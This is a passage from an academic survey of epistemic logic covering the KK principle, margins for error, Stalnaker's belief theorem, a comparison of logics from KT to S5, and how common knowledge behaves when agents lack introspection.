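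But knowledge also seems to require safety. If Magoo knows that a tree is at least 95 inches tall, he could easily have made the same judgement about a slightly shorter tree and been right without knowing it. Applying the rule there would have given him the false belief that he knew. Das and Salow answer that only beliefs formed on the same basis count against safety. They take Magoo's basis to be applying the rule to something he *knows*, which could not have led him to a false belief.

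They support this way of describing the basis by comparing it with deduction. Suppose a woman learns p from a good newspaper and infers "p or q". She could easily have picked up a false belief in p from gossip and drawn the same inference, but her conclusion still seems to be knowledge. This is hard to explain if its basis is merely inferring from something she *believes*. A critic could reply that the basis should include where the premise came from. Her conclusion would then count as knowledge because her newspaper is reliable, but Magoo's belief that he knows would not, because he would have looked at the shorter tree in the same way. Das and Salow try to exclude such rival accounts with a further constraint, which ties the basis of a piece of knowledge to the explanation of why the belief is true.

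Tarnowski objects that a rule can yield only truths when applied to knowledge and still not produce knowledge. If knowledge requires a margin for error, then "if p is true in this case, believe that it is true in the next case" is such a rule, and using it repeatedly leads to absurdity. This objection depends on the margin requirement. Tarnowski accepts the corresponding rule for belief, "if p, believe that you believe p", because it produces a true belief even when p is false. He therefore holds that we know what we believe but do not always know what we know. To decide whether we know something, we have to assess our evidence about its source, as an outsider could. A resident of Warsaw who knows the history of the Second World War has good grounds for thinking that she knows the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising took place in 1943, but not for thinking that she knows it will rain in three days.

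### Odd things to say

People do not say "It is raining, but for all I know I don't know that it is". Defenders of KK explain this with the norm that one should assert only what one knows. To know the whole sentence, a speaker would have to know that it is raining and know that she does not know that she knows it. KK rules this out, because if she knows that it is raining, she also knows that she knows it.

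Without KK, some speakers could know such a sentence. In the chain model of tree heights, when the height is 50, an agent knows that it is between 49 and 51. At 49, 50 or 51, she would not know that she knew this, because a height outside the range is always within two steps. So at 50 she knows both that the height is between 49 and 51 and that she does not know that she knows this. If knowing something were enough to make it assertable, she could say so without oddity.

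*Iteration and Preservation*, an Oxford thesis, gives two objections to this defence. The first is that the KK explanation also rules out "I don't know whether I know that p" on its own, which can be a sensible thing to say. Given KK, someone who knows that she does not know that she knows p can infer that she does not know p, and then she does know whether she knows it. The second is that the oddity is more general. "The wall is red, but it might be white and lit by a red lamp" also sounds strange, though it does not mention knowledge. "p, but it might be that q" sounds wrong whenever q would undermine the speaker's knowledge of p. An explanation of this pattern might well cover the KK cases too.

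Dorst, in *Abominable KK Failures*, offers a different sentence as evidence. Kim is an unconfident examinee who knows that Padua is in Italy but can't know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that if KK can fail, it can fail for someone who is certain of exactly the things she is in a position to know, and Kim is such a person. He also assumes that anyone who is certain of p and leaves q open is certain that if q, then p. Kim is certain that Padua is in Italy and leaves open that she doesn't know it, so she is certain that if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. Since she can know whatever she is certain of, she can know this conditional, and nothing seems to stop her from asserting it.

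But "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, it's in Italy" sounds terrible, and so does "Whether or not I know it, Padua is in Italy." Dorst adds a bet that is off if Kim knows that Padua is in Italy. If she doesn't know it, she wins a cent if Padua is there and loses a dollar if it isn't. If she acts on what she knows, she should accept, although she can win only if she lacks the knowledge that would make the bet sensible. The third-person version, "Even if Jim doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy", sounds fine. Dorst infers that such conditionals are, like Moore's sentence, true but unknowable for the speaker, which requires KK. Hewson and Kirkpatrick (2022) reply that whether Kim can know the conditional depends heavily on which theory of conditionals is correct. Dorst's evidence therefore depends on his second assumption, though that assumption follows from several standard theories.

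### People who deny KK

In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the behaviour of KK's opponents as evidence against KK. One such opponent, Dudley, says that he knows he has hands but does not have a hundred layers of this knowledge. He says only what he believes. If KK is true and he knows that he has hands, he also knows that he has all hundred layers, so he believes something he knows to be false. Since he never does that, either KK is false or he does not know that he has hands.

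Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that moving to "in a position to know" does not avoid the problem. In their example, Justine has read a series of brilliant papers against KK and has good evidence that she is not in a position to have a hundred layers of knowledge. If she suddenly came to believe that she was, her belief would go against her evidence and would not be knowledge. They add that the weaker principle, on which being in a position to know always iterates, does not explain why "I have hands, but I don't know that I know it" is odd, because someone could be in a position to know that she knows without actually knowing it.

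Greco has suggested that people's knowledge comes in fragments, each active in different situations and each obeying KK. Dudley might deny KK in the seminar room and conform to it elsewhere. But a philosopher in a seminar may cite the fact that he has hands as something he knows without having a hundred layers of knowing that he knows it. Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that his seminar-room fragment, since it obeys KK, would have to lack the knowledge he is using as his example.

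Dudley's argument shows that KK misdescribes some people, but not that it is the wrong idealisation for agents who make no mistakes about what knowledge is. Formal models with possibility sets exclude such mistakes from the start. These models also assume closure, and Goldstein and Hawthorne show that unrestricted closure causes similar trouble. People who deny closure could never know that they know things like "that animal is a zebra".

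### Conditional knowledge

*Iteration and Preservation* also contains an argument for KK that does not depend on how sentences sound. Roughly, someone knows p conditional on q if she would know p after revising her knowledge to include q. Suppose that, as long as she leaves q open, this revision only deletes the worlds where q is false from her possibility set. She then keeps everything she knew, so this principle is called preservation. Suppose also that nobody can know, conditional on q, both that p is true and that she does not know p conditional on q. This extends to suppositions the obvious point that nobody can know "p, but I don't know p". Together, these assumptions entail KK.

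The chain model shows why. When the height is 50, the agent leaves open 49, 50 and 51. On the supposition that the height is 51 or 52, only 51 remains, so she conditionally knows that the height is at most 51. If the height were 51, the same supposition would leave both 51 and 52, and she would not conditionally know this. Since 51 is the only world left at 50, she conditionally knows there both that the height is at most 51 and that she does not conditionally know this, which the second assumption forbids. The same construction works wherever accessibility is not transitive, with the supposition containing just the last two worlds of the broken chain.

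An opponent of KK can reject either assumption. It is impossible to know "p, but I don't know p" because knowledge is factive, but this reason doesn't extend to knowledge under a false supposition, which is not factive. When the height is 50, the supposition that it is 51 or 52 is false, so an incoherent result under that supposition may be harmless.

Preservation also has counterexamples. Suppose you believe that Bizet and Satie were French and that Verdi was Italian, and a reliable source tells you that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. You now think that they were both French or both Italian, and still that Satie was French. If you then learn that all three were compatriots, you should start to wonder whether Satie was Italian. But this second report was compatible with what you believed, so by preservation you should keep your belief that he was French. Magoo's case is another reason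 to doubt preservation. If he has seen that a tree is between 49 and 51 inches tall and then learns that it is 51 or 52, he should suspect that his estimate was slightly low, rather than conclude that the tree is exactly 51 inches tall. People who reject KK because of margins for error therefore already have a reason to reject preservation.

### Ranking worlds by normality

In 2014, Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne published a case that yields an argument against KK without involving measurement. Someone is about to flip up to a thousand fair coins in order, stopping as soon as one lands heads. An observer knows this, and she seems to know that he won't reach the thousandth coin. Suppose she also knows that if a particular coin is going to be flipped, she can't know in advance that it won't land tails.

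Suppose she knows that he won't flip coin n+1, which means that coin n won't land tails. By KK, she knows that she knows this. She could not know it if he were going to flip coin n, so she can infer that he won't. After 999 such steps, she knows that he won't flip the first coin, which is false.

Normality theories of knowledge rank the worlds compatible with an agent's evidence by how normal they are, and hold that she can rule out only those less normal than the actual one. Here, longer runs of tails are less normal. The table fills in the details in two ways. In the middle column, all outcomes with up to 20 flips are equally normal, each further flip makes an outcome less normal, and the observer rules out every outcome less normal than the actual one. In the right-hand column, every extra flip makes an outcome slightly less normal, and the observer rules out only outcomes more than 18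 flips longer than the actual one.

| Actual number of flips | Outcomes left open if she rules out every less normal world | Outcomes left open if she can't rule out slightly less normal worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 38 |
| 25 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 43 |

Axiom 4 holds in the middle column. If v is at least as normal as w, then any world at least as normal as v is also at least as normal as w, so P(v) is a subset of P(w). Axiom 5 fails because in the world with 25 flips she leaves open that there will be 2, but in the world with 2 flips she rules out 25. The most normal outcomes are accessible from every world, so accessibility is convergent and the model satisfies S4.2.

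Axiom 4 also fails in the right-hand column. At 2 flips the observer knows that there will be at most 20, but she leaves open that there will be exactly 20, in which case she would leave open 38. So she does not know that she knows. Williamson's model of a pointer whose apparent position may be wrong works the same way. It ranks possibilities by the size of the error and allows one extra position of slack.

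The choice between the columns depends on how seriously we take the principle about fair coins. In the middle column, if there will be 20 flips, the observer knows that the twentieth coin won't land tails, although it is fair and will be flipped. A defender of KK can say that such a long run happens less than once in half a million trials and that we have no reliable intuitions about such cases. In the right-hand column the observer never has such knowledge, except by having the thousandth coin in view as the last.

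The middle column fits defences of KK such as Greco's and Goodman and Salow's (2018). In *Epistemology Normalized* (2023), Goodman and Salow let an agent rule out only worlds *sufficiently* less normal than her own, as in the right-hand column, which allows KK to fail. Carter and Goldstein's 2021 theory allows some errors to be more normal than perfect accuracy. This changes the ranking, but axiom 4 holds on any ranking if the agent leaves open exactly the worlds at least as normal as her own.

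### Introspection as an action

Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada treat introspection as an act an agent can perform, whereas the arguments above treat it as a property she has or lacks. An agent may know p without yet knowing that she knows it, and an act of introspection changes her model so that she does. Their general act of positive introspection replaces her accessibility relation with its transitive closure.

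This act can only reduce what she knows about the world, because it adds links. In the chain model, an agent at 50 can reach every height from 0 to 100. After introspecting, she no longer knows that the height is between 49 and 51, or anything else about it that is not true at every height. In general, she still knows an ordinary fact only if she already had unlimited layers of knowledge of it. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada warn that their operations may have unintended effects on what the agent knows. They also define narrower acts, which make her introspective about one chosen proposition or add a single layer at a time.

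To reflect without losing knowledge, the agent at 50 would have to remove links instead. At 49 she would stop leaving 48 open, and at 51 she would stop leaving 52 open. She would then know that the height is between 49 and 51, know that she knows it, and so on without limit. But which links she must remove depends on the actual height, which she does not know, whereas taking the transitive closure is the same operation at every world.

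In *Dynamic Introspection*, Cohen (2021) questions whether agents must understand the events that change their knowledge. He distinguishes knowing what one knows from knowing how one came to know it and how new experience would change it. A woman who glances at a clock may learn roughly what time it is, and know that she has learned this, without knowing exactly what she learned from the glance. On Cohen's account, an agent who observes inexactly can satisfy KK but cannot have full knowledge of her own learning.

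## Choosing a logic when agents also have beliefs

Several weaker logics are available without axiom 5, and arguments about knowledge alone do little to narrow the choice. Much of the trouble with axiom 5 came from combining it with ordinary assumptions about belief, and the same assumptions can help us choose a replacement. In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), Stalnaker starts from S4, accepting positive introspection only provisionally, and adds a few principles relating knowledge and belief.

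Belief here means certainty, which Aucher distinguishes from weaker belief with the example of a conjecture in arithmetic. Someone who has checked many cases thinks the conjecture is probably true, but she does not yet believe it in this sense. Once she has found a proof and checked it several times, she is certain of the conjecture and so believes it, although the proof may still contain a mistake.

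### The belief theorem

Stalnaker adds five principles to S4:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Bel p → ¬Bel ¬p |
| Knowledge implies belief | K p → Bel p |
| Knowing what one believes | Bel p → K Bel p |
| Knowing what one does not believe | ¬Bel p → K ¬Bel p |
| Strong belief | Bel p → Bel K p |

The two principles about knowing one's beliefs assume that an agent has direct access to what she believes. Knowledge also depends on the facts, so Stalnaker does not assume that she can always tell whether she knows something. The strong belief principle, which Lenzen proposed in 1978, reflects the idea that someone who is certain of p takes herself to know p.

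Together, the principles imply that belief is definable from knowledge:

Bel p ↔ ◇K p.

She believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows p. To prove this, suppose first that she believes p. By strong belief, she believes that she knows p. Her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe that she does not know p. Since she believes everything she knows, she does not know that she does not know p either, which is what ◇K p means. Conversely, suppose ◇K p, so that she knows p at some world v compatible with what she knows. Knowledge implies belief, so she believes p at v. If she did not believe p at the actual world, she would know that she did not, so she would not believe p at v either. Therefore she believes p at the actual world.

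The consistency principle, "if she believes p, she does not believe ¬p", becomes ◇K p → ¬◇K¬p when written using only K. This is equivalent to ◇K p → K◇p, the convergence axiom, so knowledge obeys S4.2.

Belief obeys KD45. Consistency is axiom D, and both introspection axioms for belief follow because an agent knows, and therefore believes, what she does and does not believe. It remains to show that if she believes p and believes q, she also believes their conjunction. By strong belief, she believes that she knows p, so by the theorem there is a world v, accessible from the actual world, where she knows that she knows p. She also knows that she believes q, so she believes q at v. By the theorem again, there is a world u, accessible from v, where she knows q. She also knows p at u, because at v she knows that she knows p. So she knows the conjunction at u, and by the theorem she believes it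 at v. If she did not believe it at the actual world, she would know that she did not, and so would not believe it at v. She therefore believes it at the actual world.

In *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) prove that the principles imply nothing about belief alone beyond KD45. They also point out that "knowing what one believes" is redundant because it follows from strong belief and convergence. Conversely, anyone who starts with S4.2 and defines Bel p as ◇K p recovers all five principles. Strong belief, for example, holds because ◇K p implies ◇KK p by positive introspection.

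The theorem also shows when axiom 5 fails. In this system, an agent who does not know p knows that she does not know it unless ◇K p is true, that is, unless she believes p with certainty.

### Certainty in the two-state model

In a finite S4.2 model, the core is the nonempty set of worlds accessible from every world that the agent leaves open. She believes whatever is true throughout the core, because at each core world the worlds she leaves open are exactly those in the core.

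In the two-state model, only ω1 is compatible with what the agent knows at both states, so the core is {ω1}. At ω2 she believes {ω1}, which is false there, and believes that she knows it, like the professor who is sure the seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. We don't need to specify her beliefs separately, since they follow from what she would know at each state.

The same holds when we add a second agent. Suppose a colleague has read the timetable, so his possibility sets are {ω1} at ω1 and {ω2} at ω2. At ω2 he knows that the seminar is on Tuesday and that the professor wrongly thinks it is on Thursday. The professor believes he knows it is on Thursday, because he knows this at ω1, the only state her beliefs allow.

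Fred, who has forgotten whom his wife is visiting, has the same possibility sets, but the theorem wrongly implies that at ω2 he is certain his wife named her brother. He is actually undecided between her brother and her friend. Likewise, the theorem implies that the scientists who failed to notice that there were no gamma rays would be certain that the ozone layer was disintegrating. Fred violates the principle that if he does not believe something, he knows that he does not believe it. He does not believe that his wife named her brother, but he does not know that he lacks this belief, because he considers ω1 possible and would have the belief there. An inattentive agent like Fred therefore needs a separate accessibility relation for belief, with S4 as the logic of knowledge.

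Convergence also excludes some models, such as one in which Watson, on a silent night, considers it possible that he knows a human broke in and also possible that he knows a dog did. Defining belief as ◇K would make him believe both claims, although at most one can be true in the model.

### Dropping positive introspection too

Someone persuaded by Williamson's tree argument would reject axiom 4. Klein and colleagues show that whether this account of belief needs the axiom depends on whether we keep the five principles or only the definition.

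If we keep the principles and weaken S4 to KT, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45. The proofs of the theorem and of closure under conjunction given above did not use positive introspection. Knowledge can then lack it, as in this model with four worlds:

P(w1) = {w1, w2, w4}, P(w2) = {w2, w3, w4}, P(w3) = {w3, w4}, P(w4) = {w4}.

At every world the agent believes exactly what is true at w4, and all five principles hold. At w1 she knows that she is not at w3. But for all she knows, she is at w2, where she would not know this, so she does not know that she knows it.

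Adding axiom B, however, eliminates the distinction between knowledge and belief. B implies that if ◇K p is true, so is p. By the theorem, all the agent's beliefs are therefore true. This holds at every world, so she knows that whatever she believes is true. Since she also knows what she believes, she knows everything she believes, and the logic of knowledge becomes S5. The chain model of tree heights has symmetric accessibility but violates axiom 5, so no choice of beliefs for its agent can satisfy all five principles.

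The other option is to keep only the definition of belief as ◇K, with KT plus convergence (KT.2) as the logic of knowledge. Belief is then no longer closed under conjunction. Klein and colleagues give a countermodel with four worlds:

| World | Possibility set | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | {w1, w2, w3} | true | true |
| w2 | {w2, w4} | true | false |
| w3 | {w3, w4} | false | true |
| w4 | {w4} | true | true |

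At w1 the agent considers both w2 and w3 possible. She knows p at w2 and q at w3, so at w1 she believes p and believes q. She does not believe "p and q", because she knows it only at w4, which is not accessible from w1. If accessibility were transitive, w4 would be accessible and she would believe the conjunction.

She is also wrong about her own beliefs. At w2, w3 and w4 she believes "p and q", since w4 is accessible from each of them. So at w2 she knows that she believes it. Because w2 is accessible from w1, she believes at w1 that she believes "p and q", although she does not believe it there.

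Some constraints on her beliefs remain. She never believes both a proposition and its negation, and she believes anything that follows from a single belief. She also cannot believe "p, but I do not believe p". If she did, she would leave open a world where she knew it. At that world she would know p and therefore believe it, but she would also know that she did not believe p, so she would not believe it. Klein and colleagues show that a complete axiomatization requires an infinite series of increasingly complex conditions of this kind.

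High probability also fails as an interpretation of beliefs that are not closed under conjunction. Suppose a company will hire exactly two of a hundred applicants. In KT.2, someone can believe of each applicant that she will be hired, because any two of these beliefs can be true together. The applicants' probabilities of being hired must add up to 2, so at least one applicant has a probability of at most 2 percent. The agent believes that this applicant will be hired and does not believe that she won't, even though the probability that she won't is at least 98 percent. By contrast, belief under the full set of principles can be read as belief with probability 1, whether or not we accept positive introspection.

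The definition gives more sensible results for Williamson's pointer. When the pointer appears to be at 50, the agent's possibility set widens with the actual error. The smallest set, {49, 50, 51}, belongs to position 50, which she can never rule out. She therefore always believes that the pointer is between 49 and 51, as in Williamson's example. Her possibility sets are nested, so this belief combines consistently with her others. But she knows it only at 50, and she can never rule out every other position, so she does not believe that she knows it. Strong belief fails here because of the margin for error. Critics of axiom 4 can accept this, since someone who understands the limits of her eyesight may well be confident about the pointer without being certain that she knows.

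### Between S4.2 and S5

In S4.2 a true belief need not be knowledge. Gettier's case gives a simple model. Jones owns a Ford at world f. At b he does not own one but Brown is in Barcelona, and at n neither is true. Smith's possibility sets are {f} at f and {f, b, n} at the other two worlds. At b Smith correctly believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, but he does not know it, because n is in his possibility set there.

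Stronger logics restrict what an agent can leave open when her beliefs are false. In S4.3, if she leaves two worlds open, at least one must be accessible from the other. We can then rank the worlds by plausibility and let her leave open exactly those at least as plausible as the actual one. She believes whatever is true at the most plausible worlds, and when she learns something, she believes whatever is true at the most plausible worlds that remain.

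Knowledge in such a model amounts to true belief that no true information could undermine, as defeasibility theories of knowledge require. If an agent knows p, then p is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one. Whatever truth she learns, the most plausible remaining worlds will be among these, so she will still believe p. If she does not know p, then p is false at some world at least as plausible as the actual one. If she believes p, learning that one of these two worlds is actual would make her stop.

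Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge* (2013), report that Stalnaker prefers S4.2 and therefore argues against the defeasibility theory. They reply that S4.2 knowledge also coincides with undefeated true belief under a more general model of belief revision, so his objections do not apply there. Aucher derives the axiom that distinguishes S4.3, and the still stronger axiom of S4.3.2, from principles about what someone would believe given new information. This helps to motivate axioms that are hard to assess when stated only in terms of knowledge.

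S4.4 adds the axiom (p ∧ ◇K p) → K p, the contrapositive of axiom 5 restricted to true propositions, which is the version von Kutschera defended. Given the belief theorem, the axiom means that if p is true and an agent believes it, she knows it. Since knowledge always implies true belief, knowledge is the same as true belief of the strong kind. The corresponding condition on accessibility is that if u and v are accessible from w, and v is not w, then v is accessible from u. As a result, the agent leaves open only the actual world and the core.

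S4.4 gives people too much knowledge. Suppose the seminar could be on any weekday, and the professor is certain that it is on Thursday when it is actually on Tuesday. Her possibility set at the actual world is {Tuesday, Thursday}, so she knows that the seminar is on one of those two days. If it had been on Monday, she would have known that it was on Monday or Thursday. She has no means of acquiring this knowledge, which follows from her mistaken certainty and the actual day of the seminar. S4.3.2 avoids this result because it allows her possibility set to include all five weekdays. S4.4 may still suit a modeller who wants to record which of an agent's certainties are correct and does not care how she came by them, but "knows" is a misleading name for being correctly certain.

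### Keeping axiom 5

We can keep axiom 5 if we give up one of the principles about belief instead. In *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, Halpern (1996) lets W be the set of worlds compatible with an agent's information, and W′ a smaller set within W that has all the probability. The agent knows what is true throughout W and believes what is true throughout W′. Knowledge then obeys S5, belief obeys KD45, and knowledge implies belief.

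Strong belief fails in this model. Suppose someone picks a point at random from a line segment. An observer is certain that it is not the midpoint, because that has probability zero, but her information does not rule it out. So she does not know that it is not the midpoint, and by axiom 5 she knows that she does not know this. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because it makes situations relatively easy to model.

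He also shows how to keep both strong belief and axiom 5. When we evaluate a claim inside "she believes that", we treat W′ as the whole set W, so she believes her certainties are knowledge. Suppose her information allows two worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false, and she assigns probability 1 to the first. If p is false, she is in the professor's position. She knows that she does not know p, because her information allows both worlds, but she believes that she knows it. Knowledge still implies belief for claims that do not mention knowledge or belief, and for claims about her own beliefs.

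Halpern defends this restriction by noting that Lenzen's arguments for the principle that knowledge implies belief concern only claims about the world. It is much less clear what would justify a belief that one does not know p. Voorbraak drops the principle even for ordinary facts. In one of his logics, the worlds an agent believes possible need not be among those her information allows, so she can have information that p without believing p. This is reasonable for a device that carries information, or for a person who has not taken in what she has seen.

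The drawback of axiom 5 is clearest at the world where p is true. There, Halpern's agent is certain of p and correct, but she does not know p, because she has the same information at the other world. In the two-state S4.2 model, an agent with the same beliefs does know p at the world where it is true. The choice therefore depends on whether knowledge must rest on information that rules out any possibility of error. A network designer has reason to require this, but anyone who thinks that we know we have hands, even though a brain in a vat would have the same experiences, should not.

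### Evidence in hand and evidence one could obtain

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, suspect that Stalnaker's principles are plausible only because they use "knows" in two ways. If "knows p" means that someone already has evidence that entails p, then knowledge implies belief, because she should then believe p. But she can be certain of p without being certain that she already has such evidence, which counts against strong belief. Strong belief is more plausible if "knows p" means that evidence for p exists and she could obtain it. But on that reading, knowledge need not imply belief, since nobody believes everything she could discover.

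"Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief" uses S5 for what an agent knows from evidence in hand, S4 for what she could come to know, and KD45 for belief, which it defines from the other two. This adds an operator to the language, but a single notion of knowledge no longer has to satisfy principles that suit different notions.

Topology makes the idea of obtainable evidence precise. An open set represents a piece of evidence the agent could obtain, and any two compatible pieces combine into a third. The agent could know p at a world if some piece of evidence is true there and entails p. These worlds form the interior of p. Positive introspection follows because the same evidence is true at every world in the open set, so it also entails that she could know p. The logic of all such models is S4.

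Suppose a woman could measure her height to any finite precision, and let p be the proposition that she is not exactly six feet tall. A sufficiently precise measurement will show that p is true if it is, but no measurement can show that p is false, because each one leaves open slightly different heights. If she is exactly six feet tall, she cannot know p, and she cannot know that she cannot know it, so axiom 5 fails even though she reasons correctly.

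Convergence fails here as well. If she is exactly six feet tall, no measurement rules out that she could know she is taller than six feet, and none rules out that she could know she is shorter. If belief were ◇K, she would believe both. Baltag and colleagues prove that, with belief defined this way, Stalnaker's principles hold exactly when the topology is extremally disconnected. This means that an open set stays open when we add every world that no obtainable evidence separates from it. The logic of knowledge is then S4.2. Ordinary measurement does not meet this condition, so a modeller who adopts S4 because it describes obtainable evidence needs a further reason to adopt S4.2.

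### Comparing the logics

The table's column on false belief shows each logic with Stalnaker's five principles added. The next column concerns an agent who does not know p and does not know that she does not know it.

| Logic | Frame condition | False belief | Unnoticed ignorance of p | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT | reflexive | possible | possible; she may also know p without knowing that she knows it | Williamson, where margins for error vary in width |
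| KTB | reflexive, symmetric | impossible, because the logic becomes S5 | possible; positive introspection also fails | Floridi, for "being informed"; Williamson's simplest margin models also give KTB |
| S4 | reflexive, transitive | possible, but the logic becomes S4.2 | possible, including through inattention | Hintikka |
| S4.2 | reflexive, transitive, convergent | possible | possible; given the belief theorem, only if she believes p | Lenzen, Stalnaker |
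| S4.4 | reflexive, transitive; if w sees u and v, and v is not w, then u sees v | possible, but every true belief is knowledge | possible only if p is false | von Kutschera |
| S5 | equivalence relation | impossible, unless we give up strong belief or restrict "knowledge implies belief" | impossible | Aumann, Halpern and Moses, for knowledge as information |

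## Common knowledge among agents who lack introspection

The logic chosen for individual agents also determines how common knowledge behaves, because common knowledge depends only on which worlds can be reached through chains of the group members' accessibility relations. This is true whether or not those relations are partitions.

Reachability is always transitive, because a chain from w to v and a chain from v to u together make a chain from w to u. Common knowledge therefore satisfies positive introspection even if no individual agent's knowledge does. Suppose p is common knowledge at w and agent a considers v possible there. Every world reachable from v is also reachable from w, so p is common knowledge at v too. Since v was arbitrary, a knows at w that p is common knowledge. This doesn't give her positive introspection in general, because common knowledge of p already requires unlimited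 layers of knowledge, and knowing that p is common knowledge adds nothing to them.

Without introspection, common knowledge is a strong requirement even for a group with one member. Baltag and Smets point out that an agent's common knowledge "with herself" is in general the same as her knowledge only if she satisfies axiom 4. Otherwise, it covers only what she knows, knows that she knows, and so on without limit. In the chain model of tree heights, an agent at 50 knows that the height is between 49 and 51, but her common knowledge with herself is only that it is between 0 and 100.

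### What a group inherits from its members

If every member's accessibility relation is reflexive and symmetric, so is the group's reachability relation, because one can follow a chain of symmetric links in either direction. Reachability is also transitive, so it is an equivalence relation, and common knowledge obeys S5 even if the members themselves violate both introspection axioms.

Suppose two people look at a tree. Both can tell an oak from a birch, but each can judge height only to within an inch, as in the chain model. If the tree is a 50-inch oak, chains of links lead from it to oaks of every height but never to a birch, so it is common knowledge that the tree is an oak. It is not common knowledge that the tree is at most 52 inches tall, because some of those oaks are taller. The same holds starting from an oak of any height, so it is common knowledge that the 52-inch limit is not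 common knowledge.

Without symmetry, common knowledge inherits fewer properties from individual knowledge. If the members' knowledge satisfies S4, their common knowledge satisfies S4 but not always S5, as when two people share the possibility sets of the two-state model. If the members' knowledge satisfies S4.2, their common knowledge can fail to satisfy convergence. Suppose Ann and Carl talked about having lunch but didn't settle on a day. Ann is certain that they agreed on Thursday, and Carl is certain that they agreed on Friday.

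| World | Ann's possibility set | Carl's possibility set |
|---|---|---|
| w: they agreed on no day | {w, x} | {w, y} |
| x: they agreed on Thursday | {x} | {x} |
| y: they agreed on Friday | {y} | {y} |

Each agent's relation is reflexive, transitive and convergent. But the group's relation is not convergent, because x and y are both reachable from w and no world is reachable from both x and y. Stalnaker's definition of belief therefore does not extend to groups. An individual in S4.2 believes p when, for all she knows, she knows p. If a group believed p whenever its common knowledge was compatible with p being common knowledge, Ann and Carl would together believe that they had agreed on Thursday and also that they had agreed on Friday.

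Common belief behaves differently again, because beliefs can be false. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines it by applying the same construction to the members' belief relations. If the members satisfy KD45, common belief keeps positive introspection but can lose negative introspection, a failure that the economists Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring have also studied. For example, the professor is sure that the seminar is on Thursday and believes that this is common belief. Her colleague has read the timetable and knows that the seminar is on Tuesday, so the Thursday date is not common belief. But since the professor believes that it is common belief, the group has no common belief that it is not.

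Negative introspection for common belief fails only if some member mistakenly believes that a proposition is common belief. Suppose p is not common belief at some world, but a chain leads from there to a world where it is. Some link in the chain must go from a world where p is not common belief to one where it is. The link belongs to some member, who believes at the second world that p is common belief. Because she is fully introspective, she has the same beliefs at the first world, where p is not common belief, so she is mistaken there.

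Stalnaker notes that one consequence of negative introspection survives, which is that it is always common belief that whatever is common belief is true.

| Members' logic | What the group operator is sure to satisfy | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| KT, S4 or S4.2 | S4 | convergence, axiom B, axiom 5 |
| KTB or S5 | S5 | none of the S5 principles |
| KD45 (belief) | axioms D and 4, and common belief that whatever is common belief is true | factivity, axiom 5 |

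### Fixed points and self-evident events

The iterated definition builds up common knowledge one layer at a time. A different definition treats it as a fixed point: p is common knowledge when p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. To remove the apparent circularity, let E(X) be the set of worlds where everyone knows X. We then look for sets X that satisfy

X = p ∩ E(X).

In *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (Zenger 2026), p is common knowledge exactly when p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. This principle holds without any assumption about introspection. Several propositions may satisfy it when substituted for "p is common knowledge", and common knowledge of p is the largest of them.

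In models with possibility sets, the two definitions agree. Let I be the set of worlds where p is true, everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. At any world in I, everyone knows all of these claims, so each agent's possibility set there lies inside all of them and hence inside I. Everyone therefore knows I, which makes I a fixed point. Any other fixed point X is contained in p and in E(X), so it is also contained in E(p), in E(E(p)) and so on, and therefore in I.

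The iterated and fixed-point definitions of common knowledge can give different results if agents cannot combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge. Let the worlds be the numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., plus an extra world ∞, and let p be true everywhere except at 0. At 0 a lone agent knows where she is, and at every other number n she cannot rule out n−1. At ∞ she knows of each number that she is not there, but she does not know that she is at ∞. For any k, she has k layers of knowledge of p at every world except the numbers from 0 to k. At ∞ she can rule out those numbers, so she has every finite layer. But she has all the layers only at ∞, so she does not know that she has them all. So p is common knowledge at ∞ under the iterated definition but not under the fixed-point definition.

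In *Three Views of Common Knowledge*, first published in 1988, Barwise (2016) argued that the fixed point is the better analysis of the intuitive notion. He thought the assumptions needed to make the definitions equivalent are false for knowledge but fairly plausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations. This suits the local-state reading, on which knowing is having information.

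Economists often use a third description, which makes it easier to see what is common knowledge in a model. An event F is self-evident to an agent if she knows F whenever F occurs, so that P_a(ω) ⊆ F for every state ω in F. If knowledge is factive, an event A is common knowledge at ω exactly when some event F ⊆ A contains ω and is self-evident to every member. If A is common knowledge at ω, the set of states reachable from ω is such an event. Conversely, no link leads out of an event that is self-evident to everyone, so every state reachable from ω lies in F and therefore in A. In Stalnaker's example, two people are sitting in a room when the lights go out, and this immediately becomes common belief.

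Introspection affects which events are self-evident. The event that a knows p is self-evident to her if she satisfies axiom 4, but otherwise it may not be. If her relation is symmetric, the complement of any event self-evident to her is also self-evident, since a link into the event from outside would imply a link out of it. In the two-state model, {ω1} is self-evident but its complement, {ω2}, is not. On the chain of heights, any event that contains some heights but not others must contain a height next to one it omits, and at that height the agent does not know that the event holds. So the only non-empty self-evident event is the set of all the heights.

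### The sailboat

People who judge heights with a margin for error therefore have no common knowledge about an object's height beyond what is true along the whole chain. Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that defending axiom 4, and with it introspection, against Williamson would not restore common knowledge.

In Lederman's example, Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a stage, where the hosts first show a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with one with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller than the first and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses when the second mast is not taller, or when the other player does not press, loses $100. It is clearly public between them that the second mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues against the view that whatever is public in this way,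 among people for whom it is also public that they reason ideally, is common knowledge.

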